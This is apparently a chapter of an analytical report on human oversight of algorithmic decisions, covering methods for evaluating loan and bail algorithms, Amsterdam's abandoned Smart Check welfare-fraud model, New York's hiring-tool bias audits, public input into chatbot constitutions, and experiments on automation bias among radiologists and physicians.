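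When a loan is refused, nobody learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. Choosing at random which applications come with AI advice partly solves this problem. Suppose loan officers decide 1,000 applications without advice and approve 700. Of those loans, 600 are repaid and 100 end in default. The officers decide another 1,000 applications with advice and approve 750, of which 640 are repaid and 110 end in default. Because the applications were assigned at random, about the same number of applicants in each group would repay a loan if they got one. With advice, the officers approved 40 more of these applicants, so they wrongly refused about 40 fewer. They also approved ten more loans that ended in default. The advice was therefore worthwhile unless a default does more than four times as much harm as a wrongful refusal. This reasoning assumes that the advice affects repayment only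 through the officer's decision.

The same data give only a range for the number of errors the machine would make alone. Suppose it would have approved 60 of 1,000 applicants whom the officers refused. It would have made 60 fewer errors than the officers if all 60 would have repaid, and 60 more if all would have defaulted. This range of 120 errors per 1,000 cases could easily be too wide to tell whether the officers help. Ben-Michael and colleagues narrow the range by combining outcomes from both groups in a trial, but they can't reduce it to a single number without further assumptions.

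Researchers can also compare lenient and strict judges where courts assign cases more or less at random. They take the defendants whom lenient judges released and have an algorithm pick the riskiest to detain until the detention rate matches that of stricter judges. They then compare the crimes committed by the remaining defendants with those committed by defendants whom the stricter judges released. These outcomes are all on record because everyone in the comparison was actually released. The method tests the algorithm only as a way of detaining more people than lenient judges do, and it provides no evidence about defendants whom every judge would detain.

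### Goals outside the prediction

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) estimated that an algorithm could reduce crime by defendants awaiting trial by up to 24.8% without jailing more people. Judges who disagree with the algorithm are not necessarily mistaken, because they may care about things it does not predict, such as racial inequities or violent crime in particular. An evaluator who scores decisions on one outcome will count the pursuit of any other goal as error, a distortion that Ludwig and Mullainathan call omitted payoff bias.

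Judges may have goals that a prediction leaves out, and how much this matters depends on the decision. American bail law directs judges mainly to the risk that a defendant will flee or endanger the public, so a prediction covers much of what they have to decide. Sentencing also involves culpability, remorse and what the crime deserves. Evaluators can check several outcomes instead of one, and Kleinberg and colleagues found that their algorithm could also reduce violent crime and the share of Black and Hispanic people in jail. This makes it less likely that judges were accepting more crime to achieve those other goals, though they may still have had goals that nobody measured.

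Evaluating oversight by a single measure can miss other values that people are weighing. Virginia courts gave judges a risk score for people convicted of nonviolent felonies, and young defendants tended to score high because age strongly predicts reoffending. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that judges were systematically lenient towards them anyway, in line with a long tradition of treating youth as a reason for a lighter sentence. Full compliance with the score's recommendations would have raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 15 percentage points relative to older ones, but the actual increase was four points. An evaluation based only on reoffending would count much of that leniency as bad prediction, and Stevenson and Doleac suspect that earlier studies overestimated judges' errors for this reason.

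Evaluators still can't excuse every override by assuming that it served some unstated value. In the Virginia courts where the scores had most influence, judges were also more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores. One safeguard is for officials to declare their goals before the evaluation starts. Evaluators can then give credit for leniency towards young defendants and still count unequal treatment by race as an error.

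## Does human review during design build social values into a system?

When officials declare a system's goals in advance, other people can dispute them. Design-stage review also lets people dispute every other choice developers make before a system goes into use, including choices that reviewers of individual cases cannot change.

Amsterdam's Smart Check, an algorithm for picking out welfare applications to investigate, is an unusually well-documented attempt to do this properly. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) is the product of a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. The city gave the reporters several versions of the model and data on how it had rated real applicants. Early reviewers had a chance to question:

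- The purpose. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, asked why it did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but never apply.
- The target variable, which is what the model predicts. Smart Check predicted whether an application was "investigation-worthy", and the city admitted that this label was open to interpretation.
- The data. The team trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. If caseworkers had wrongly suspected one ethnic group more often, the model could learn to do the same.
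- The threshold. The model flagged applications that scored above 0.56, and a lower threshold would have exposed more people to investigation.
- The decision to build. According to the city's own documents, applicants filled in 95% of applications unclearly or incompletely. Bagchi (2025), in *AVG Onderzoek*, a report for the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, asks why the city did not fix that first, since it might then have needed no algorithm.

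### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Until 2007 Amsterdam visited every welfare applicant at home. It later relied on caseworkers to refer suspicious applications to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants and in some cases turn up unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing a model to take over the caseworkers' first screening, hoping to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of those cases. The national government had just been caught using an algorithm in a childcare benefits scandal in which it wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, so Amsterdam set out to follow the advice on responsible AI closely. It chose a type of model whose reasoning people can inspect. The final version used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and number of registered addresses, and left out gender,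 nationality and age.

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council opposed it. The council was an advisory body of up to 15 welfare recipients, advocates and other representatives. City staff first presented the plan to it in autumn 2021, and in March 2022, after two more meetings, it advised the city to stop. Its objections appear on openresearch.amsterdam, a research platform on the city's projects. Members thought it was discriminatory to treat age as a sign of fraud, and disproportionate to process so much personal data when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. They also objected that the city was using algorithms on its citizens without transparency or democratic control.

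The developers responded by using fewer variables and removing those that might discriminate, including year of birth. The council had changed what went into the model, but the city overruled its objection to having one, and development continued.

The city also had to decide what "fair" meant. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives results for the first version by four common measures:

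| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group that it wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrong flags among people with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags among people it flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures but Dutch applicants by the last, because flags against Dutch applicants were more likely to be mistaken. Amsterdam chose the second measure, reasoning that needless investigations harm the people investigated, so each group should bear an equal share of them. It rejected the last as too focused on the model's efficiency.

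No technical fix would have satisfied all four. By the city's debatable label, the figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47% of the Dutch ones had an application worth investigating. When groups differ like this, narrowing the gap on one measure widens it on another.

In 2022 the city ran the model on about a year of recent applications, and experts reinvestigated those it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one. The team then reweighted the training data. It gave less weight to investigation-worthy applications from people with a non-Western nationality and more weight to their unproblematic ones, and did the reverse for people with a Western nationality. This almost closed the gap on the city's chosen measure. But the gap in the reliability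 of flags grew, and so did the excess of wrong flags against full-time parents.

De Zwart had similarly warned that balancing the results for migrants as a whole could leave the model unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postal codes, and that such biases would be hard to detect.

In 2023 the city tried the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 live applications. According to Lighthouse Reports, it mostly led to more investigations and was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also changed direction. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others.

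The threshold was probably too low for ordinary use, because more than half of the training cases were investigation-worthy, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of applicants. Raising it would have reduced the number of flags. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, but chance may have played a part, since each group had few wrong flags.

The city's evaluation was more favourable. According to openresearch.amsterdam's summary, the model appeared to work better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The two accounts are hard to reconcile because, according to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city had no direct comparison. In both accounts, the city could not rule out discrimination.

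That led Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, to end the pilot in November 2023, although the project team had wanted about another year to refine the model. The city council backed his decision in April 2024. The city estimated that the project had cost around €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

Amsterdam went back to relying on its caseworkers, although its 2022 tests had found that they, like the model, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, points out that by returning to the old process, the city also chose to accept a biased one. The city promised a report on bias among its staff but has postponed it several times. Officials can reasonably refuse to adopt a new system that they can't show to be fair, but refusing it doesn't help people whom caseworkers wrongly refer for investigation.

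Design-stage review made a difference here. Testing exposed a bias and led the team to change the model, and the city abandoned the system before using it more widely. But the evidence that ended the project came from live applications, after most of the bodies consulted had approved it.

### Impact assessments and ethics boards

In an impact assessment, an organisation analyses a system's risks in advance and describes how it will control them. The GDPR requires one when processing personal data is likely to pose a high risk to people. Smart Check had several, including one on human rights. *Researchworthiness*, Smart Check's entry in the Algorithm Register, a public list of Dutch government algorithms, describes the resulting safeguards, including training and work instructions to prevent automation bias. It also states that the model treats groups more equally than staff did and judges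 applications better. Those claims were written before the pilot and were still there when the city last edited the entry in September 2025, two years after the pilot had put them in doubt.

Many systems get less scrutiny than this. Bagchi asked the ten largest Dutch municipalities for their assessments of algorithms that detect fraud or profile people by risk, and obtained documents on 11 algorithms from four cities. Tilburg used such algorithms but had assessed none of them. Where assessments existed, it was often unclear what the data protection officer had advised, although the law requires municipalities to ask for that advice. Breda ignored its officer's advice. The city searched poor neighbourhoods for signs of fraud, which led to intrusive home visits, and later told journalists that it had continued even though it knew it lacked a legal basis.

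An assessment can reveal a conflict of values without resolving it. According to the minutes of an ethics discussion about an Amsterdam anti-poverty project, staff acknowledged that the project sacrificed some privacy to help people in financial trouble. They were still looking for a legal basis and thought that politicians should also give their views.

Bits of Freedom campaigns on these issues, but official auditors have found similar problems. In Utrecht, which has its own ethics assessment for algorithms, Rekenkamer Utrecht's *Publiekssamenvatting rekenkamerrapport ‘Verantwoord omgaan met algoritmes’* (2025) found that staff did not always follow the rules and mostly did not check whether their safeguards worked. Rekenkamer Utrecht's *Rapport ‘Verantwoord omgaan met algoritmes’* (2025) calls for the ethics assessments to be less optional. Rekenkamer Rotterdam's *Gekleurde technologie*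 found that, without careful records, nobody could trace how the city had settled the ethical questions raised by its welfare algorithm, which used low literacy as a proxy variable and so risked biased results.

Ethics boards bring in outsiders, usually as advisers. Groningen set up an independent committee on data and technology, which told the city that its data management was not good enough to make full use of generative AI. The committee also warned that adopting Microsoft's AI assistant could make the city dependent on the company. This advice is useful, but the city's executive decides whether to follow it.

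### New York's bias audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, race and ethnicity category by dividing its selection rate by that of the most-selected category. If a tool selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. Under a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking that law. The law's supporters hoped that publicity would discourage the use of biased tools, because job seekers could avoid them and employers would want to be seen using fair ones.

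A few months after the law took effect, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would, for up to half an hour each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, according to *Null Compliance* (2024).

The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies solely on its output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer whose recruiters give the score no more weight than an interview may not need an audit, even if another employer using the same software does. Outsiders can't check how much weight the score really gets. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. An employer can therefore avoid design-stage review by pointing to the people who do case review, which is a perverse result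 for human oversight.

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published results were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several of the auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. A poor ratio could help someone sue the employer, so lawyers may consider it safer not to publish. The reports also left out 20% of the ratios because the groups were too small, and most of these were for indigenous groups.

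One company did change its behaviour, deciding not to use automated tools for jobs in New York although it used them elsewhere. Nobody knows whether the law has made hiring fairer, because there is no way to tell how many employers it covers.

The audits also vary. The city's rules largely leave auditors to decide how to get access to an algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) lists similar difficulties among the common obstacles to auditing, including restricted access to data and uncertainty about which fairness measure suits the case.

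Enforcement was weak as well. In December 2025 the state's Comptroller published an audit of the city department responsible, summarised in DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed 32 published bias audits and identified one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. They also made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, and 75% never reached the department.

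The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It now has more money, more staff and a commissioner interested in algorithmic decision-making, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how automated tools affect employees.

### Who gets to speak

Paul de Koning, who managed the Smart Check pilot, doubted that the Participation Council would ever have approved it. He thought its members were too emotional about the benefits system and too afraid of another scandal. They were not a cross-section of Amsterdam, but they knew what an investigation is like, and their worry about discrimination proved better founded than the experts' approval. The city abolished the council in 2024.

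Developers of chatbots can't easily identify a group of affected people, because almost anyone may use their products. Two companies have instead surveyed large numbers of people. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. *Collective Constitutional AI* reports that participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers merged the statements with broad support and reworded them as a "constitution", a list of principles that a model uses during training to criticise and revise its own answers.

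About half of the ideas in this public constitution matched those in Anthropic's own. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. Anthropic then trained one model on each constitution. The two models did about equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. On a standard test of social stereotypes, the model trained on the public constitution showed less bias in all nine categories.

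This research is good evidence that public input can change a model's behaviour without making it less capable. It had a much smaller effect on Anthropic's products. When the company released Claude 3 in 2024, it announced that it had added one principle from the research, on respect for disability rights.

In 2025, OpenAI instead started from rules it had already written. For its *Collective alignment* project, it asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank answers to contentious questions, and compared their preferences with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. Participants largely agreed with the document. Where they disagreed, OpenAI drafted possible changes, adopted some, and postponed or rejected others.

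A thousand people can represent a population better than 15 can, but each of them has less influence. In these projects, the companies chose the questions, and their staff decided what to do with the participants' answers. Anthropic's method also left out statements that divided the participants. That is sensible for a list of shared rules, but it gave the public no say on the questions where people disagree most, which a democracy normally settles by a vote.

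### Who can stop a project

None of the people consulted on Smart Check could veto it. The Participation Council and de Zwart advised against it, but the city went ahead. Members of the elected city council had political power over the project but learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to begin, after years of development. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green council member, felt they were being informed rather than asked. She also thought the many protocols had obscured questions that no checklist could answer, such as when profiling is justified.

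Public auditors have made the same point. Amsterdam's audit office urged the mayor and aldermen, who form the city's executive, to make decisions themselves about the fairness of algorithms. It also urged them to discuss with the council how certain the city should be that a system is unbiased. The executive accepted this in October 2023, the month before Groot Wassink stopped Smart Check, and agreed that high-risk algorithms should come to it for approval (Gemeente Amsterdam, *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen*, 2023). Rotterdam's audit office also argues that ethical risks call for political choices and should not be left to civil servants, according to Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico’s AI deel 2*.

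Politicians can do this only if they know what officials are building. Rekenkamer Utrecht found that the city council received information too general to judge whether the city was using algorithms well. When politicians don't act, the decision may fall to judges. In 2020 a court in The Hague found SyRI, a national system for identifying possible welfare fraud, unlawful on privacy grounds, long after the government had finished designing it.

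### Whether the values last

A fairness test before launch shows how a model treats one set of people. Smart Check met the city's chosen standard on past applications but failed it on new ones. Hilde Weerts, a fairness researcher quoted in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, thinks this limit is unavoidable because one can only really establish discrimination after it has happened. She would rather tackle the underlying causes of discrimination than correct a model afterwards.

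Design-stage review therefore has to continue in some form once the system is running. One way is an annual audit like New York's, which relies on data from real use. But these audits come too late for candidates the tool has already rejected. Employers may also combine their data with that of others who use the same tool, which can hide a problem at one company.

*Applied and Filtered* (2026), which audited a public employment agency using five years of its decisions, found that independent research on how public systems behave in practice is still scarce. Between such audits, an unfair output reaches the person concerned unless someone reviewing individual cases catches it.

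## Do reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

Most controlled studies of this question come from medicine. Researchers there can often determine the right answer without relying on the reviewer, for example from a biopsy or years of follow-up, and can choose in advance which AI outputs will be wrong.

### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

In an experiment by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with help from what they believed was an AI system. They assigned each mammogram a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The system suggested the right category for the first ten, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust it, and then a wrong category for 12 of the remaining 40.

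The most experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. Less experienced radiologists did far worse with wrong suggestions:

| Experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Implied error rate over all 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 38% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 36% |
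| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 29% |

The hit rate therefore ranged from about 20% to 46%. Someone who accepted every suggestion would have been wrong on 12 of the 40 mammograms, or 30%. By the formula for errors after review, the very experienced radiologists would have had about the same error rate. The inexperienced ones would have done worse, because they changed a fifth of the right suggestions and corrected only a fifth of the wrong ones.

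But nobody read the mammograms without seeing the suggestions, a limit the researchers acknowledged, according to Diagnostic Imaging. The 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may simply have been harder to read.

A later experiment, led by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham, included the missing comparison. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026) reports that ten readers read a set of mammograms unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marks suspicious areas. The analysis covered 60 cases, including 14 cancers that the tool failed to mark. The typical reader found 71% of those cancers unaided, but only 39% with the tool.

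Cameras tracked the readers' eyes. When the tool had missed a cancer, readers fixed their gaze on the image slightly less often (0.44 times a second instead of 0.47) and for slightly less time. These differences are small compared with the fall in detection, so looking less carefully is probably only part of the explanation. Readers may also have looked at the cancer and decided it was harmless because the tool hadn't marked it.

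The tool's false alarms did much less damage. On 14 cases in which the tool marked something harmless, readers correctly dismissed 39%, up from 21% when they worked alone. One reason may be that the tool attached a score to each mark. On one normal mammogram, six of the ten readers raised a false alarm when working alone. When the tool marked areas of that image but scored them at only 10% to 35%, two readers raised a false alarm.

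### Physicians who had taken a course on AI

Warning people about a system's errors is an obvious remedy, and the AI Act asks providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias. Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan for *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. In the summer of 2025, each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician.

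Half of the physicians, chosen at random, received the chatbot's recommendations unaltered. The other half received versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Examiners who did not know which group a physician belonged to scored the reasoning. Physicians who received unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, compared with 73.3% for those who received the versions with errors. The first group named the right diagnosis as most likely in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second.

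Those averages include the three cases where both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on these, the physicians with planted errors named the right diagnosis in roughly 62% of the altered cases. In the cases they got right, they either rejected the bad advice or never asked for it. That is much better than the radiologists did with wrong suggestions, but it still means that bad advice led to about three fewer correct diagnoses in every ten altered cases.

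The trial can't show whether the training helped, because every participant had taken it. It also had no group working without AI, so some of the gap may reflect the good advice one group missed rather than harm from the bad advice. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single or limited studies, which don't establish how large or lasting the effect is. But the trial's researchers wrote the errors themselves, so the result doesn't depend on how good GPT-4o was. A stronger model that made the same mistakes could mislead physicians just as much.

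### A system that gets worse

An overseer may also have to notice that a system has stopped working properly. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this with 48 participants in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. They call the participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students and only 11 were experienced doctors. Each participant listened to 40 heart sound recordings and classified them as normal or abnormal. All had learned beforehand that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation.

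In fact, the researchers had set its recommendations by hand. It was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that and none of the last ten. As a further clue, the picture of the sound waves for each of the last ten came from a different recording than the sound.

Half of the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they heard the recording. The others listened, gave their own classification and rated their confidence in it before seeing the recommendation, and could then change their answer. Psychologists call this second procedure cognitive forcing. It is meant to keep people from anchoring on the recommendation and then looking for reasons to agree with it.

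Across both groups, accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block, people did worse than the AI, which was 90% accurate. In the later blocks, they did better than the AI but worse than people judging without it. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so people caught 58% of the AI's mistakes there. Anyone who realised this could have scored 100% by choosing the opposite answer each time.

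Judging first showed no sign of the expected benefit. In the last block, participants who had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's recommendation were right 52% of the time, against 65% for those who saw it at the start, though scores varied so much within each group that chance could explain the gap. The answers people gave before seeing the recommendation were about as accurate in the last block as in the first, so the recordings had not become harder. After seeing it, participants changed more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse.

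Few participants noticed that the system had become less reliable. Six of the 48 mentioned it afterwards, and 18 did when asked directly about changes. In the block where the AI was always wrong, the average trust rating was a neutral 3.0 out of 5. The judge-first group became less confident in their own unaided answers, although these were no less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants who disagreed with a supposedly excellent system doubted themselves instead of the system.

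The AI deteriorated in the same order for everyone, so tiredness may have contributed, and the mismatched pictures make the last block hard to interpret. Participants also had no patient to examine. But real malfunctions are likely to be subtler than a fall from 90% to zero within 40 cases, and a doctor who uses a tool a few times a day is less likely to notice the pattern. The researchers think hospitals and developers are better placed to detect such failures because they can follow a tool's results across many patients.

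### When outcomes seem to confirm the error

The heart-sound participants never learned whether they had been right, but *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) found that physicians did not learn from outcomes even when they saw one after every decision.

In two experiments, physicians treated 60 fictitious patients with a made-up disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The physicians decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless because both groups responded identically. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 physicians, the drug was useless and 70% recovered either way. At the end, the physicians rated how effective the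 drug had been for each group.

| Experiment | Patients' label | Share given the drug | Physicians' rating of the drug (0–100) | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug works | Highly sensitive | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Drug works | Less sensitive | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Drug is useless | Highly sensitive | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Drug is useless | Less sensitive | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians' decisions help explain why they missed the mistake. At the treatment rates in the first experiment, a physician would see about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients recover but only 14 of the other 30. The difference arises entirely because more of the first group got the drug, but it looks like evidence that the label is correct. To find the error, physicians had to compare treated patients across the two groups. In the second experiment, they also had to notice how well people did without the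 drug, but they left only six or seven of the "highly sensitive" patients untreated.

The task was artificial. The physicians, recruited online, had only the label and the outcomes to go on, and were not told whether the AI had passed any tests. Vinas and colleagues had found the same pattern among members of the public in an earlier version that did not explicitly attribute the labels to AI, so the weakness may lie in how people treat labels of any kind. Either way, a system that sorts people into groups can lead its overseers to produce data that appear to prove it right.

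### Studies in which reviewers did better

*A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging trial. The trial tested AMIE, an experimental medical system from Google based on a large language model, using the records of 107 real patients with suspected inherited heart disease. Two general cardiologists assessed each patient, one with AMIE's help and one without. Specialists in inherited heart disease then judged the assessments without knowing which ones AMIE had assisted. They found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of the assisted assessments and 24.3% of the unassisted ones. Important content was missing from 17.8% of the assisted assessments and 37.4% of the unassisted ones.

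The cardiologists who used AMIE reported that it made up something clinically significant in 6.5% of cases. In one, it described excessive muscle ridges in the heart's main pumping chamber, which the imaging report did not mention. When the cardiologist questioned this, AMIE retracted it. In another case, AMIE's assessment was that two measurements of a patient's heart function contradicted each other and that one must be wrong. A cardiologist checked the chart and found that the patient had received treatment between the two tests, information AMIE did not have.

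The data don't establish O'Sullivan and colleagues' conclusion that cardiologists identify such inventions most of the time. The only count comes from the cardiologists themselves, who would not have reported an invented finding they believed. Nobody planted errors or checked AMIE's statements independently, so the number of inventions they missed is unknown, and some may be among the errors that the specialists found in the assisted assessments. The trial does provide good evidence that general cardiologists did better work with AMIE than without it, but it did not test AMIE alone.

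In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists reviewed mammograms from 220 women after a first reading by either an AI or another radiologist. The researchers knew from pathology or two years of follow-up which women had cancer, so they could count the errors the reviewers missed. Across all first readings, AI and human combined, the reviewers corrected 213 of the 446 wrong ones (48%) and changed 68 of the 1,314 right ones to wrong (5%). This cut the share of wrong readings from 25% to 17%.

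These radiologists were also more sceptical of the AI than of their colleagues. After accounting for whether the first reading was correct, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the AI had made that reading. Second readers also corrected errors more often when they knew who the first reader was, in 19.1% of examinations compared with 13.6% when they did not.

This is evidence that people don't always defer to machines. But the advantage came mainly from dismissing the AI's false alarms, which may have been easier to recognise than a colleague's. The AI also raised so many false alarms that final decisions were less accurate when it read first (80.8%) than when a radiologist did (85.0%). One of the researchers works for the company that makes the AI.

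### Better than people alone, worse than the best

Single experiments differ so much that it helps to look across many. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, which is the usual human-in-the-loop arrangement.

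On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a medium to large effect. But they fell 0.23 standard deviations short of whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. The combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 where people were better than the AI, but where the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54.

In two tasks from one set of experiments, the AI was right 73% of the time. People sorting photographs of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, so they must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors in every 100 photographs. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right only 55% of the time alone, barely better than guessing. With the AI they reached 69%, so they rejected more of its right answers than its wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also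 good at telling when to trust the AI.

If that is correct, reviewing individual outputs improves accuracy most when the system is weaker than its overseer. But organisations tend to have the strongest reasons to buy a system when it is better than their staff.

The average loss also appears in a much larger update on generative AI, *AutoAnalysis*, by the same three researchers. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) drew 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in their earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The earlier analysis had left open the possibility that the loss was specific to early systems. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that it found no overall effect in either direction when limited to studies from 2022 and 2023.

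AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduces the loss from 0.35 to 0.20. More fundamentally, only 171 of the 1,955 results come with a measurement of the AI alone, so most of this research can show that AI helps people but not whether adding a person improves on the AI's own performance.

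Medical studies show the same gap. Sánchez recounts a randomised trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Results were better in a Swedish screening trial with almost 106,000 women, where AI-supported reading of mammograms found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 for the standard reading by two radiologists. The Swedish trial is strong evidence that the combination outperforms people alone, but it doesn't show how often radiologists corrected the AI or how the AI would have performed unsupervised.

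### What separates good detection from poor

Expertise helps, though not everywhere. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI flagged an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called 63% unremarkable without the AI but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers called 63% unremarkable both times. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports something similar for trainee radiologists who received deliberately wrong estimates of cancer risk. Accuracy fell among early trainees but held steady among more advanced ones.

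In the heart-sound trial, by contrast, experience made no difference, and physicians in the fictitious-drug study did no better than the public. Both results fit the idea that expertise protects people only when they can use it to work out the right answer themselves. Physicians couldn't use their medical knowledge to work out how an invented drug works. Few of the heart-sound participants were cardiologists, and many were still students.

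Having reviewers judge a case before they see the machine's answer has less evidence behind it than its popularity as a remedy suggests. Of the medical experiments described here, only the heart-sound trial assigned the order at random, and it found no benefit from judging first. Participants could still change their answers after seeing the machine's, and that was when they went wrong. The trial did not test DWP's practice of never showing reviewers the risk score.

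Reviewers seem much better at catching errors that are easy to see. In Sossavi and colleagues' study, second readers dismissed 63% of the AI's false alarms caused by large, benign calcium deposits, 46% of those caused by tiny ones and only 21% of those caused by benign lumps. A cardiologist can check an invented finding against the imaging report. But when the software fails to mark a cancer, reviewers have no mark to check, which may be why the readers in the eye-tracking experiment did so badly with unmarked cancers.

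Reviewers can also miss errors in fluent text. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* describes an experiment in which surgeons rated language models' answers to 15 complex cases, then saw experts' answers and could revise their ratings. They withdrew approval in 7.6% of ratings and newly granted it in only 2.6%. The surgeons had the expertise to recognise these mistakes, but did so only after seeing the experts' answers.

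Finally, people are more likely to miss things they rarely see. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses experiments in which students looked for cancerous cells among images of white blood cells. The students missed a larger share of the cancerous cells when these were rarer, and missed 51% when only 10% of the images showed one. In signal detection terms, rarity raises the threshold for reporting a problem. Overseeing an accurate AI system is a similar task because its errors are rare, though these students were looking for cells rather than AI errors.

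This suggests that most experiments overestimate how often reviewers catch mistakes. The mammography suggestions were wrong in 30% of the test cases, and the chatbot's advice was wrong in half. A good system in daily use might be wrong in only 2% of cases. Reviewers may also lose skills they no longer practise. But a doctor with a real patient has more at stake than a volunteer in an experiment, and may be more careful.

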